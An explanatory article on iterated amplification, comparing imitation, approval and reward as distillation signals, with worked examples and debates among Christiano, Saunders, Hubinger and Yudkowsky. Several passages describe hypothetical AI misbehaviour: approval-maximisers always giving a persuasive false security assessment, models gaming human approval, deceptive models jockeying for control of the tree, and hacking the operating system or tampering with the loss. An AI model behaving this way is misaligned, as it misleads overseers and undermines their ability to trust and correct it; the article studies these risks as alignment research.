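# Imitation, approval and reward as training signals for the distillation step in iterated amplification

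## What is iterated amplification, and what does its distillation step do?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could do, or even check, alone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was at OpenAI when the first experiments came out, originated the method. It relies on the fact that a person with a team of assistants can manage harder problems than the same person without one. Here the assistants are copies of the model being trained. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to the copies. Developers then train the model to give the resulting answer by itself, without splitting up the question, and use copies of the improved model as assistants for the next, harder round.

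Iterated amplification alternates between two steps. *Amplification* combines a person and several copies of the model into a slower but more capable system. *Distillation* trains a single fast model on a signal from that system. The signal can take more than one form, and its form affects both how capable the model becomes and how far people should trust it.

### Where training signals come from

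Machine learning needs some way to evaluate a model's performance, which textbooks tend to assume exists. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that evaluation could come from. For some tasks, a program can provide it, as when it applies the rules of Go to determine who won. For others, a person can provide it by doing the task, such as labelling a photograph, or by judging an attempt. A third group of tasks is "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can take in enough of such a task to demonstrate it well or judge an attempt reliably. A model could in principle learn from how a transit system turns out, but each result would take about ten years.

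The usual substitute is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what people want, such as user-reported satisfaction. A model that maximises this measure hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, which is why Christiano and colleagues treat the missing training signal as a safety problem as well as a practical one.

Iterated amplification builds the missing training signal out of smaller ones. It assumes that a person can do very small pieces of the task and can break a large piece into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with network defence. A person can split "defend these servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The smallest pieces are questions a person can answer directly, such as whether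 a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

### Some vocabulary

A *model* here is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs improve by some measure. Its *policy* is its rule for picking an output in each situation. A language model's policy, for example, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. In *supervised learning*, developers train the model on inputs paired with the outputs they want. *Imitation learning* applies the same idea to behaviour, training the model to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation.

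*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstration. The model tries something and receives a number (the *reward*), and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which the algorithm adds up rewards. When the reward comes from human judgement, people can't rate every attempt, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

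A policy that trains against a reward model can drift a long way from where it started, so developers often charge it for drifting. The charge uses *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. If the original model answers "yes" half the time and the trained one does so nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

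### Two rounds of the loop

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Amp(M) is also the *overseer*, meaning the source of the training signal. Each iteration replaces M with Distill(Amp(M)).

A small example, adapted from one of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, shows what each step contributes. Take ten lockers, each holding a slip with the number of another locker. From locker 1 the slips lead to 4, 9, 2, 7, 10, 3, 6, 8, 5 and back to 1. Every question has the form "starting from this locker, where do you end up after so many steps?", and the person is willing to open two lockers and no more. (The slips change from one batch of questions to the next, so the model has to learn to follow slips in general and can't memorise one route.)

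At first the model answers at random. The person ignores it, opens two lockers, and finds that locker 9 is two steps from locker 1. After training on many such answers, the model can answer any two-step question in a single call.

The question in round one is which locker is four steps from locker 1. The person asks one copy for two steps from 1 and gets 9, then asks another for two steps from 9 and gets 7, which is the answer. No copy could have answered the four-step question alone, so working together makes the system stronger. Developers then collect many four-step questions with their answers and train the model on them until it can answer such a question in one call. This distillation step teaches the model nothing that the person and two copies couldn't already do together, but it reduces the work to a single call.

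In round two, the question is which locker is eight steps from locker 1. The person asks the model which locker is four steps from locker 1 (locker 7), then which is four steps from locker 7 (locker 8). After training on eight-step answers, the model can answer these questions in a single call too.

The person asked only two questions each time, even as the number of steps the model could handle doubled. Without distillation, a 64-step question would need a tree of 31 people and 32 two-step calls to the model, whereas with distillation each training question needs one person and two calls, however long the walk is.

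Mistakes also build up. If a copy is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that depends on two copies is right about 96% of the time, and distillation lowers accuracy a little more. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs. The model always scored below the amplified system it was learning from, and that system scored slightly below the model's own accuracy on questions one level easier.

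*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) gives multiplication as an example of how distillation can sometimes fail outright. A person can break 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and so on down to single digits, but a small network can't learn to multiply large integers in one pass, even from correct examples. In general, an exponentially large tree of calls can't be compressed into a single call, so the hope is for a good approximation.

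The precedent for that hope is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which Ajeya Cotra compares to Christiano's scheme in her summary of it, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, and a slow search calls the network many times to find better ones. Training then teaches the network to predict what the search would have chosen, and the next search starts from the better network. The result falls short of perfect play but is very strong by human standards. An important difference is that iterated amplification has no external standard for a good answer, whereas the rules of Go determine who won and therefore whether the search is any good. In iterated amplification, the standard lies in how the person splits questions and combines the replies.

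### The first experiments

The 2018 experiments tested whether a loop with no outside standard would learn anything at all, or whether the model would chase its own errors. Christiano and colleagues chose five algorithmic tasks:

- applying a permutation up to 64 times (the locker problem, with 64 lockers);
- evaluating a variable defined by a chain of assignments;
- summing a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern;
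- finding the distance between two points in a directed graph;
- finding which tree in a forest a given point belongs to.

A short hand-written program took the human's place and split each question into subquestions. To limit calls to this program, as one would with an expensive human, the researchers trained a second network to predict how it would split questions and combine answers. This network worked with copies of the main model to produce answers in bulk, and the main model learned from them by supervised learning. All of this ran in parallel rather than in separate rounds, so the main model's training targets changed as it improved.

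For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. The amplified version learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and used roughly twice the computation per question. But it needed far less from the expert. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the splitting program, depending on the task, and was not given the correct answers to the hard questions.

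That is decent evidence that the loop can be stable, but it doesn't show whether people can split up real problems, because every decomposition here was exact and known in advance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and list other simplifications. The training questions already included the easier questions that the hard ones broke down into, and a designer would otherwise have to make sure of this. A locker model that practised only eight-step questions, for example, would be useless as an assistant. Distillation also used only supervised learning, whereas they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the overseer and training the model to maximise it.

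Another limit is that most of these questions had a single right answer that a program could compute. On such questions, the overseer's answer is also the one the overseer would rate highest, so the experiments couldn't have shown a difference between training a model to give the first and training it to give the second.

### With people, and with language models

The nearest follow-up with real people is a project on summarising novels, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. In the amplification step, human labellers could write or judge a higher-level summary by reading the model's summaries of the parts, without having read the book. Distillation had two stages.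 The model first learned to copy summaries that labellers had written. Then the labellers compared pairs of the model's own summaries, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser against that reward model, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy. About 5% of the resulting book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. The project didn't need a person to choose how to divide the task, and Wu and colleagues leave open how many natural tasks can be divided this easily.

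Some recent work on language models has the same outline but relies on a check that iterated amplification is meant to do without. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small model retrained on its own successful plans more than doubled its performance within five generations; the procedure discards every attempt that doesn't solve the task. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop that uses an exact program as its verifier, and the gains stayed within what the original model could already reach given enough tries. In both cases, as in Go, a program can supply the training signal.

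Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) also uses the name, announcing language models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". In the company's version, the amplification step consists of extra computation, such as longer reasoning or sampling several responses, and no person splits up questions.

The original proposal remains a research idea. It belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing protocols can adequately supervise automated safety research, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.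 The same worry applies to amplification. Agreement among five copies of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent witnesses, and the 96% figure in the locker example assumed independence.

### What the overseer hands over

The loop does not specify which training signal passes from Amp(M) to the model. Christiano and colleagues present supervised learning as one design decision among several, and Hubinger's catalogue treats versions with different signals as separate proposals. In the comments under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, one early reader remarked that the overseer is a passive template in some versions and an active judge in others. Another thought the imitation version was safe and the reward-optimising version was not, and asked for separate names.

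In the network defence example, the overseer might be a security engineer with a team of model copies. Under the imitative objective, the model learns to write the assessment of the network's weak points that the engineer and the copies would have written. Under the approval objective, the model writes the assessment, the overseer rates it, and training pushes the model towards whatever gets the highest rating. Under the reward objective, the model might carry out a month-long audit, with probes, reports and repairs, and learn to maximise the total reward that the overseer gives over the whole job. A step that gets no reward on the day can still lead to reward weeks later, through its effect on the network or the engineer. *Recursive reward modelling*, in which earlier models help people judge the work of later ones, is the main example of the reward objective.

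## How do the three training signals differ?

The imitative objective trains the model on answers that the overseer wrote, whereas the approval and reward objectives train it on scores for its own behaviour. Each has a short formula. To keep the formulas readable, suppose there is only one question. O(a) is the probability that the overseer, Amp(M), would answer it with a, and π(a) is the probability that the model in training would do so. (π is the usual symbol for a policy.)

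### Imitation

The imitative objective is to maximise

Σ O(a) log π(a)

which is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the overseer's answers. To train on it, developers record the overseer's answer to a question and check how probable the model considered that answer. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more probable. A language model writes word by word, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

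The sum above equals Σ O(a) log O(a) minus the divergence KL(O‖π). The first term doesn't depend on the model, so the score is highest when π and O are the same. A perfect imitator therefore gives every answer, including the bad ones, exactly as often as the overseer would. The overseer's opinion of an answer doesn't affect the score, because the formula contains no rating.

### Approval

The approval objective is to maximise

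Σ π(a) V(a)

where V(a) is the overseer's rating of answer a. The average now runs over the model's own answers, and the overseer doesn't have to write any. The letter V follows Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay in which Christiano defines it as the extent to which the human operator would consider an action good, on reflection.

Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* first proposed the idea as an alternative to building agents that pursue goals. An agent called Arthur estimates how his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action from 0 to 1 if asked and given a few hours to decide, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur acts on predictions, Hugh seldom has to rate anything. The essay already suggests giving Hugh assistants and using one approval-directed agent to help oversee a more powerful successor. Hubinger defines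 approval-based amplification by putting Amp(M) in Hugh's place and treating each rating as the reward for a single step.

Arthur compares every available action, which is impossible when the actions are all the texts a model could write. A standard algorithm called REINFORCE gets around this by sampling. The model writes an answer, the overseer rates it, and the algorithm adjusts the model by the rating times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. (The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of adjustment that raises a quantity fastest.) This works because

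∇ Σ π(a) V(a) = Σ V(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) V(a) ∇log π(a)

where the last step uses the fact that ∇log π(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a). The right-hand side is an average over answers that the model itself produces, so ratings of sampled answers are enough to estimate it.

If all ratings are positive, each update makes the sampled answer more likely. Algorithms therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average rating, so that an answer rated 0.6 becomes less likely when the average is 0.8. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the gradient estimates much less noisy.

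The corresponding gradient for imitation is Σ O(a) ∇log π(a). Imitation and approval both raise the log-probability of particular answers. Imitation gives equal weight to every answer the overseer wrote, while approval weights the model's own answers in proportion to their ratings.

Approval training depends on how the overseer uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Suppose instead that Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying off. Arthur now stays off, since 0.995 is higher than 0.99. Christiano advises overseers to make ratings reflect how good or bad the possible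 outcomes are, and to mark down risky behaviour even when it turns out well.

The overseer can also compare two answers instead of scoring one. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* uses a comparison C(a, a′) in place of the difference V(a) − V(a′). If the overseer's preferences form a consistent ranking, the best answer is the one ranked first. If they form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, no answer is best. Training, if it settles, then settles on the solution to a two-player game in which each player tries to offer the preferred answer. If the three preferences are equally strong, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

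### Reward over an episode

The reward objective is to maximise the average, over the episodes the model generates, of

R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s₁ is the situation at the first step, a₁ is what the model does in it, T is the number of steps, and R is a reward model fitted to the overseer's feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns what to achieve from the user, and a reinforcement learning agent works out how. Both train at the same time, so the user can keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

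The overseer often gives feedback by comparing two stretches of behaviour. A common way to fit R assumes that the overseer prefers the first stretch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first stretch's total reward minus the second's. If the first stretch's total is one point higher, the overseer has a 73% chance of preferring it. The fitting procedure searches for the R that makes the overseer's actual choices most probable.

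Approval training can also use a reward model, which developers fit to ratings of single answers to save the overseer's time. Reward training, unlike approval training, sums rewards over an episode. In the REINFORCE gradient, the weight on each action is its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it. Suppose that on the first day of the network audit the model asks the engineer for wider access, which earns 0.3, and its next two steps earn 0.8 and 0.9. Before any baseline is subtracted, the request gets a weight of 0.3 in approval training and 2.0 in reward training.

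An overseer who rates single steps can still consider their long-term effects. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025), relies on this. It optimises each action separately, using a human's judgement of whether the action is generally good. The human may think years ahead, but what actually happens after the action never affects its score. MONA is a current form of the approval objective, with a human as the rater instead of Amp(M), which iterated amplification would use.

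Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results a person can't judge alone. In this scheme, earlier agents help the user judge later ones. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every novel. Earlier agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the user would give feedback based on their reports. Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of supervised or imitation learning. Unlike in the locker example, the assistant does a different job from the agent it helps to train, since it assesses novels rather than writing them.

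The three objectives also require different skills from the overseer. Imitation requires the overseer to produce a good answer, while for approval it is enough to recognise a good answer or a good next step. With reward, the overseer can wait and judge the outcome, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it. Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but think it holds again once the user also asks for an explanation.

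### Three answers to one question

Suppose the security engineer and the model copies have to assess whether a company's servers are safe. They could write a sound assessment, a mediocre one, or one that is false but very persuasive. They would hardly ever write the false one, but if someone showed it to them, they would rate it slightly above the sound one.

| Assessment | Overseer writes it | Overseer rates it | Perfect imitator gives it | Perfect approval-maximiser gives it |
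|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 0.90 | 70% | never |
| Mediocre | 29.9% | 0.50 | 29.9% | never |
| Persuasive but false | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.1% | always |

The perfect imitator receives an average rating of about 0.78, because three in ten of its assessments are mediocre. The approval-maximiser receives 0.95 but is wrong every time, because it always gives the false assessment, which is rated 0.05 higher than the sound one. It would do the same for any lead, however small.

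This result depends entirely on one bad rating. If the overseer recognised the false assessment and rated it 0.10, the approval-maximiser would always give the sound one, which is clearly better than what the imitator does. With an overseer who judges answers well, approval training produces a model that outperforms the overseer's own average work, but if the overseer mistakenly rates a bad answer highest, the model always gives that answer.

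It can also take a long time for the blind spot to show. Imagine a toy model that starts as a perfect imitator and has one adjustable score per assessment, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The first expected update raises the sound assessment's score about 490 times as much as the false one's, simply because the model gives the sound one so much more often. The false assessment even becomes rarer at first. The push on the sound assessment turns negative only when the average rating passes 0.90, which happens once mediocre assessments are less than an eighth as common as false ones. From then on the false assessment takes over. A developer who stopped early would have a model that was better than the imitator and no sign that anything was wrong with the objective. (A KL penalty would change where training ends up.)

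When an episode consists of one assessment, reward training has the same target as approval training, except that the reward model's estimates replace the overseer's ratings. If the overseer had rated a thousand of its own assessments, the false one would probably appear about once in the reward model's training data, so the model's estimate for it could be much too high or too low.

### The claim that imitation and reinforcement learning converge

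William Saunders argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (posted on the AI Alignment Forum as William_S, 2019) that the choice of signal matters less than it may appear. He had been trying to see how approval training could improve the overseer from one round to the next, since a model that learns to choose good moves in an Atari game doesn't obviously help anyone judge moves. He answered that judging a move breaks down into further questions, such as what the most useful information about its consequences would be. Reinforcement learning can improve the answers to those questions too, which gives the overseer better information for judging moves.

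Saunders then made a more general claim about questions with a set of possible answers that the amplified model can rate. His "imitation" update starts with the current model's answer, samples others, has the amplified model rate each one, and trains the model to give the highest-rated answer. His reinforcement learning update uses REINFORCE with the same ratings. Given perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both converge to the answer that the amplified model rates highest. Saunders concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't change which tasks the system can perform or make it perform them in a radically different way.

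The researchers Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the first update isn't imitation. Dai thought an imitator should give the answer the amplified model would give, so if the amplified model searches only a little, perhaps for safety, the imitator's answers should reflect that limited search. Shah pointed out that the update still works if an ordinary reward function replaces the amplified model's rating, so the update is a reinforcement learning method that happens to use random search. He said imitation would mean collecting the amplified model's own answers to many questions and training on those.

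In the server example, the result depends on how many candidates the search considers. If it draws them at random from the assessments the overseer would write and keeps the highest rated, then a search with one candidate is plain imitation, and the model learns from a false assessment one time in a thousand. With ten candidates, the winner is sound about 99% of the time and is a large improvement over a single draw. With a thousand, the winner is false 63% of the time, and with five thousand it is false 99% of the time. "Unlimited computation" in Saunders's claim means a search with no limit on the number of candidates, while Dai's restrained overseer considers only a few.

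Saunders replied that he meant imitating a human who may do anything, including search through every possible answer for the one with the best rating. Imitation allows this by default. One could tell the human to search only a little, but that might make the system less capable, and someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

Dai and Shah make the stronger case about what to call the update. The two objectives agree only when the overseer always gives the answer it would rate highest, which Saunders had in effect assumed. But his reply shows that imitation doesn't protect against an overseer who searches too hard. When Dai asked whether REINFORCE would eventually find an answer that exploits a weakness in the amplified model's ratings, Saunders agreed and said that the same problem occurs with imitation. This is true of his version, because the model copies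 whichever answer the search selects.

Shah also asked why anyone would want reinforcement learning here. Its main use is to sort out which of many past actions led to a reward, and a single rated answer seems to leave nothing to sort out. Christiano replied that reinforcement learning was the distillation procedure he usually mentioned when describing the scheme, except perhaps in the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. The model still has to write its answer one word at a time, so the algorithm needs REINFORCE and a baseline. He added that one could instead call the problem a "contextual bandit", where a player in each round sees some information, chooses one action and gets a payoff, and the choice doesn't affect the next round.

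In Shah's description, the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action adds a word, and the reward is zero until the answer ends, when the overseer rates it. "One step" in the approval objective thus means one answer, and all the words in the answer share one rating. Christiano also mentioned a variant in which the assistant interacts with the overseer during the evaluation instead of just answering a single question. He called this variant generic reinforcement learning, and Shah took it to be recursive reward modelling.

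### Turning one signal into another

Some of the confusion in that thread came from using algorithm names to refer to objectives. Shah used "imitation learning" to mean the log-probability method. Christiano normally had other methods in mind, such as inferring a reward function from the overseer's behaviour (*inverse reinforcement learning*) and then training a model to maximise it. A developer can use reinforcement learning for any of the three objectives, including imitation.

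Adversarial training is the clearest case of imitation trained by reward, because the AI maximises a reward that measures only how human its output looks. In the setup described in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, one network, the imitator, writes an answer, and a second, the distinguisher, classifies answers as written by a human or by the imitator. The imitator is rewarded for fooling the distinguisher. Christiano gives a version with explicit payoffs in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The distinguisher sees one action from the human and one from the AI. If it correctly identifies the AI's action, it gets 1 and the AI gets −1; otherwise, the payoffs are reversed.

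In the server example, a model that always gave the false assessment would do badly at this. An ideal distinguisher that sees one assessment at a time, half of them from each source, would assign a 99.9% probability that any false one came from the model. A model that always gave the sound assessment would also be detectable, because 59% of the sound assessments would come from the model. The distinguisher can do no better than chance only if the model matches the overseer's rates of 70, 29.9 and 0.1 per cent. Real distinguishers may miss subtle differences. In Arbital's *Imitation and justification*, Christiano suggests having the human and the model explain their choices as well, partly so that the distinguisher can understand what the human was doing and detect a model that gives bad reasons.

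A model trained for approval can work in some of the same ways as one trained for reward. In *Learn policies or goals?* on Arbital, Christiano asks the reader to imagine trying to win the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible strategy would be to watch the aliens, infer what they value, and help them get it. A model trained for approval could do the same, and would then need only enough ratings to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes the overseer wants. But it would treat the inferred goals as an approximation and drop them wherever it expected the overseer to object.

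Approval can also become close to imitation if the overseer changes what the rating measures. Christiano suggests this in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, where a rater scores how well the model's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Suppose the overseer writes an assessment first, then rates the model's version 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The expected ratings of the three assessments are now 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, so the best policy is always to give the sound one. A strict imitator would give it only 70% of the time, as the overseer does. Maximising the chance of a match produces the overseer's most common answer, so if that had been the mediocre assessment, the model would always give that one.

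Two long texts almost never match word for word, so a real overseer would have to judge how close they are. Hubinger notes that approval-based amplification can have the same theoretical limit as imitation if the human measures how far the model's answer is from what they would have done before seeing it. The order matters because someone who has just read a persuasive false assessment may believe they would have written it themselves.

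## What would each objective produce if training succeeded perfectly?

No real training run gets a perfect score on its objective. Hubinger still thinks it worth asking what a perfect scorer would be like. He calls an objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. ("Outer" separates this from *inner alignment*, the question of whether training really yields a model that pursues the objective.)

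The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes. A perfect imitator of a team of engineers would repeat their oversights, but Hubinger still wants to call it aligned.

He gives two reasons for caring about a limit that nobody will reach. The first is that objectives outlast the systems trained on them. Researchers have replaced the network designs used for image classification several times but kept the objective of classifying images correctly, so work on objectives is less likely to go out of date. The second is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. Tests on today's models cover only the scores those models reach. If the behaviour is also known to be good at the highest possible score, a breakdown at extreme scores becomes much less likely.

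For the toy model trained on approval of its server assessments, tests early in training would have given no warning, but anyone who asked which assessment gets the highest rating would have seen that it was the false one. However, knowing what perfect training would produce doesn't fully determine how a half-trained model will behave. It may pursue something that merely correlates with the objective, or pretend to pursue the objective. Hubinger claims only that a good result in the limit makes Goodhart's law less likely to cause problems.

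### Unrolling the loop

To find the limit for imitation, start with any model M₀. After perfect training, M₁ answers exactly as Amp(M₀) would, which means as a person with access to M₀. M₂ answers as a person with access to M₁, and therefore as a person consulting people who consult M₀. Each round adds a layer of people and pushes M₀ one layer further down. If the rounds never stop, M₀ drops out of the picture and only people remain. The model that the process approaches satisfies

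M = Amp(M)

so another round of amplification and distillation would leave it unchanged.

Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), he called it his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one.

In the locker example, HCH would answer a 64-step question using 63 people and no trained model, and the 32 people at the bottom of the tree would open the lockers. Hubinger points out that getting a model to match HCH on every question would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

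The equation M = Amp(M) doesn't guarantee a sensible answer by itself. Suppose the person's rule was to ask a copy the same 64-step question and repeat the reply. Every possible answer would then satisfy the equation, and the loop would preserve whatever answer M₀ gave. The subquestions have to get easier until someone can answer directly.

Under the approval objective, perfect training makes M₁ give whichever answer a person with access to M₀ would rate highest, and M₂ whichever answer a person with access to M₁ would rate highest. When that second person consults M₁ about a rating, M₁ still gives the answers that a person with M₀ would rate highest. The limiting tree therefore alternates layers of people and models, with the newest model at the top. Each model maximises the approval of the part of the tree below it.

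Hubinger warns against thinking of this limit as the answer that HCH would approve of most. HCH contains no models, whereas here everyone who rates an answer has taken advice from models trained to get high ratings.

Suppose the security engineer is rating an assessment of the servers and asks an assistant whether the logs contain signs of an intrusion. In HCH the assistant answers as another engineer would. If one such answer in a thousand is false but very persuasive, as in the earlier table, an engineer whose work depends on a hundred such answers has about a 10% chance of getting at least one false one. Bad messages therefore do occur in HCH, but they are rare and nobody has selected them. In the approval tree, the assistant gives a false answer whenever its own rater would have scored one highest, so the bad messages occur where the raters are weakest.

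Recursive reward modelling unrolls into a tree of the same shape, in which each model maximises a reward model fitted to feedback from a person who consults the previous model. Hubinger finds this even harder to describe because the reward model, the agent and the person's feedback all change together, so even a single round has no known limit. A perfect approval-maximiser at least gives the top-rated answer. The recursive tree contains many reward-modelling processes, any of which might produce a deceptive model.

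If the models have goals beyond the reward in their own episode, and those goals differ, the models contributing to a final answer may "jockey for control of the tree", in Hubinger's phrase. In the network audit, a model that summarises the logs might slant its summary towards one repair, while a model that checks passwords slants its report towards another. The engineer would get two unreliable reports and a worse audit, so the rivalry would reduce the system's capability as well as its safety.

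### Why Hubinger trusts only one of the trees

Every part of HCH is a person, and developers choose the people and write their instructions. Hubinger argues that this makes it possible to reason about what the parts will do and how they will interact. He hopes that all the optimisation in the tree will come from the people, and not from other sources such as ideas that spread between them because they are catchy.

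The approval and reward trees offer no such starting point. To predict their behavior, one has to predict arbitrary models, each trained for approval or reward from a different subtree. Hubinger doesn't claim to know that the result would be bad, but he thinks it extremely likely that models can game human approval, since people do this to one another all the time, and a tree full of models doing it would be very far from safe.

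In theory, the closeness rating described earlier turns the approval tree back into HCH. Hubinger doubts that it would in practice, even if the person always writes an answer before seeing the model's. The person still has to read the model's answer to rate it, and reading it can change how they think about the rating. For instance, a model could include an argument that two quite different answers are equivalent.

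He contrasts this with a *counterfactual oracle*, a proposed question-answering system that receives a score only when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot raise its score by persuading a reader. A simple program that compared the two texts could not be persuaded either, but training on its scores would just be a form of imitation.

### What a perfect score leaves open

An early critic of the definition argued that no objective could meet it. For any model with a perfect score, we can imagine a second model that gives the same outputs but begins each run by hacking the operating system. The second model would also get a perfect score, but it is plainly not trying to do what we want. The critic's other example was a model that commits "mind crimes", such as simulating beings who suffer, while computing the right answer.

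Hubinger replied that a model's outputs should include everything it sends out through any channel, so the hacking model's outputs differ from the honest one's and it no longer gets a perfect score. He would also count any way of hacking the loss as part of the loss's specification. This deals with the operating system, at least in theory, but does less about the mind crimes, which take place inside the computation. It also means that the claim is about an idealised loss, since the log-probability score that developers would actually use for imitation measures only the text.

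Rohin Shah questioned whether policies that score perfectly are the right thing to study. He noted that the best policy for almost any real-world loss is arguably to tamper with the loss so that it always reads zero. Optimal behaviour can be strange in ways that never matter for the systems people build.

Considering only the text produced, exact imitation does have an advantage over training on a score. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's cube is easy, but checking that it does only that, and doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals, is much harder. A score for solving cubes doesn't measure whether the program does anything else. An exact imitation of a person has only the properties that the person's own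 work has, so nobody needs to test it for hidden extras.

Yudkowsky, a critic of the overall scheme, found this the most interesting part of it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem but didn't think it plausible. He was relying on a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that an imitation only good enough to fool a human reader would lose the advantage completely, because it could contain anything a human can't detect.

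### Whether good people make a good tree

Hubinger has defended HCH by saying it is "just a bunch of humans". One reader replied that human society is also just a bunch of humans, and it often does things no intelligent person would decide to do.

Yudkowsky makes a more detailed case using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols so that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky observes that the person inside can't even use the room to order a meal they would like, since they don't know which symbols are about food. Likewise, the good intentions of the people in a tree have no effect on plans that none of them understands. Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass messages without any of them seeing the whole, which Yudkowsky called a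 "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Yudkowsky's test case is a group of workers who know arithmetic in the morning and can reach algebra by the evening, when their time runs out. Inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, takes a real understanding of calculus. The only way he can see for the workers to invent it is to operate, step by step, a larger program that does understand calculus. They could all be decent people and still be unable to tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

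Christiano conceded that a group of aligned people can together carry out an unaligned search. But he thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, and that combining parts doesn't always produce it. His plan is to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He thought experiments on simple tasks were the way to find out whether hard thinking can be divided up like this. The first experiments on iterated amplification didn't answer this question, because each task came with a known, exact way of dividing it.

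Yudkowsky's argument shows that building HCH entirely from good people doesn't guarantee that the whole is aligned, and Hubinger accepts that the people in the tree might carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. The argument doesn't refute the narrower point that these people can follow instructions. The instruction Hubinger mentions most is not to run arbitrary *Turing machines*, which are mathematical models of computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one at a time, by fixed rules. In effect, this tells people not to carry out the steps of a program they don't understand.

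Whether a useful tree could obey that instruction depends partly on how much each person gets to read. Saunders has described the fear that a message, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, corrupts whoever reads it, and that they then pass it on. One safeguard is to show each person very little at a time, but it isn't clear how people could then do complex work except by following rules mechanically, which the instruction forbids. Hubinger doubts that this restricted version can do very much, so he would let people read more, which increases the risk of their reading a corrupting message.

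### Search, and the price of forbidding it

The people in HCH would also need a rule against searching through huge numbers of possible texts for the one they most approve of. Saunders raised this with Hubinger as a detail that must be filled in before HCH differs in kind from the approval tree. Without that rule, HCH contains the same approval-maximising, carried out by people.

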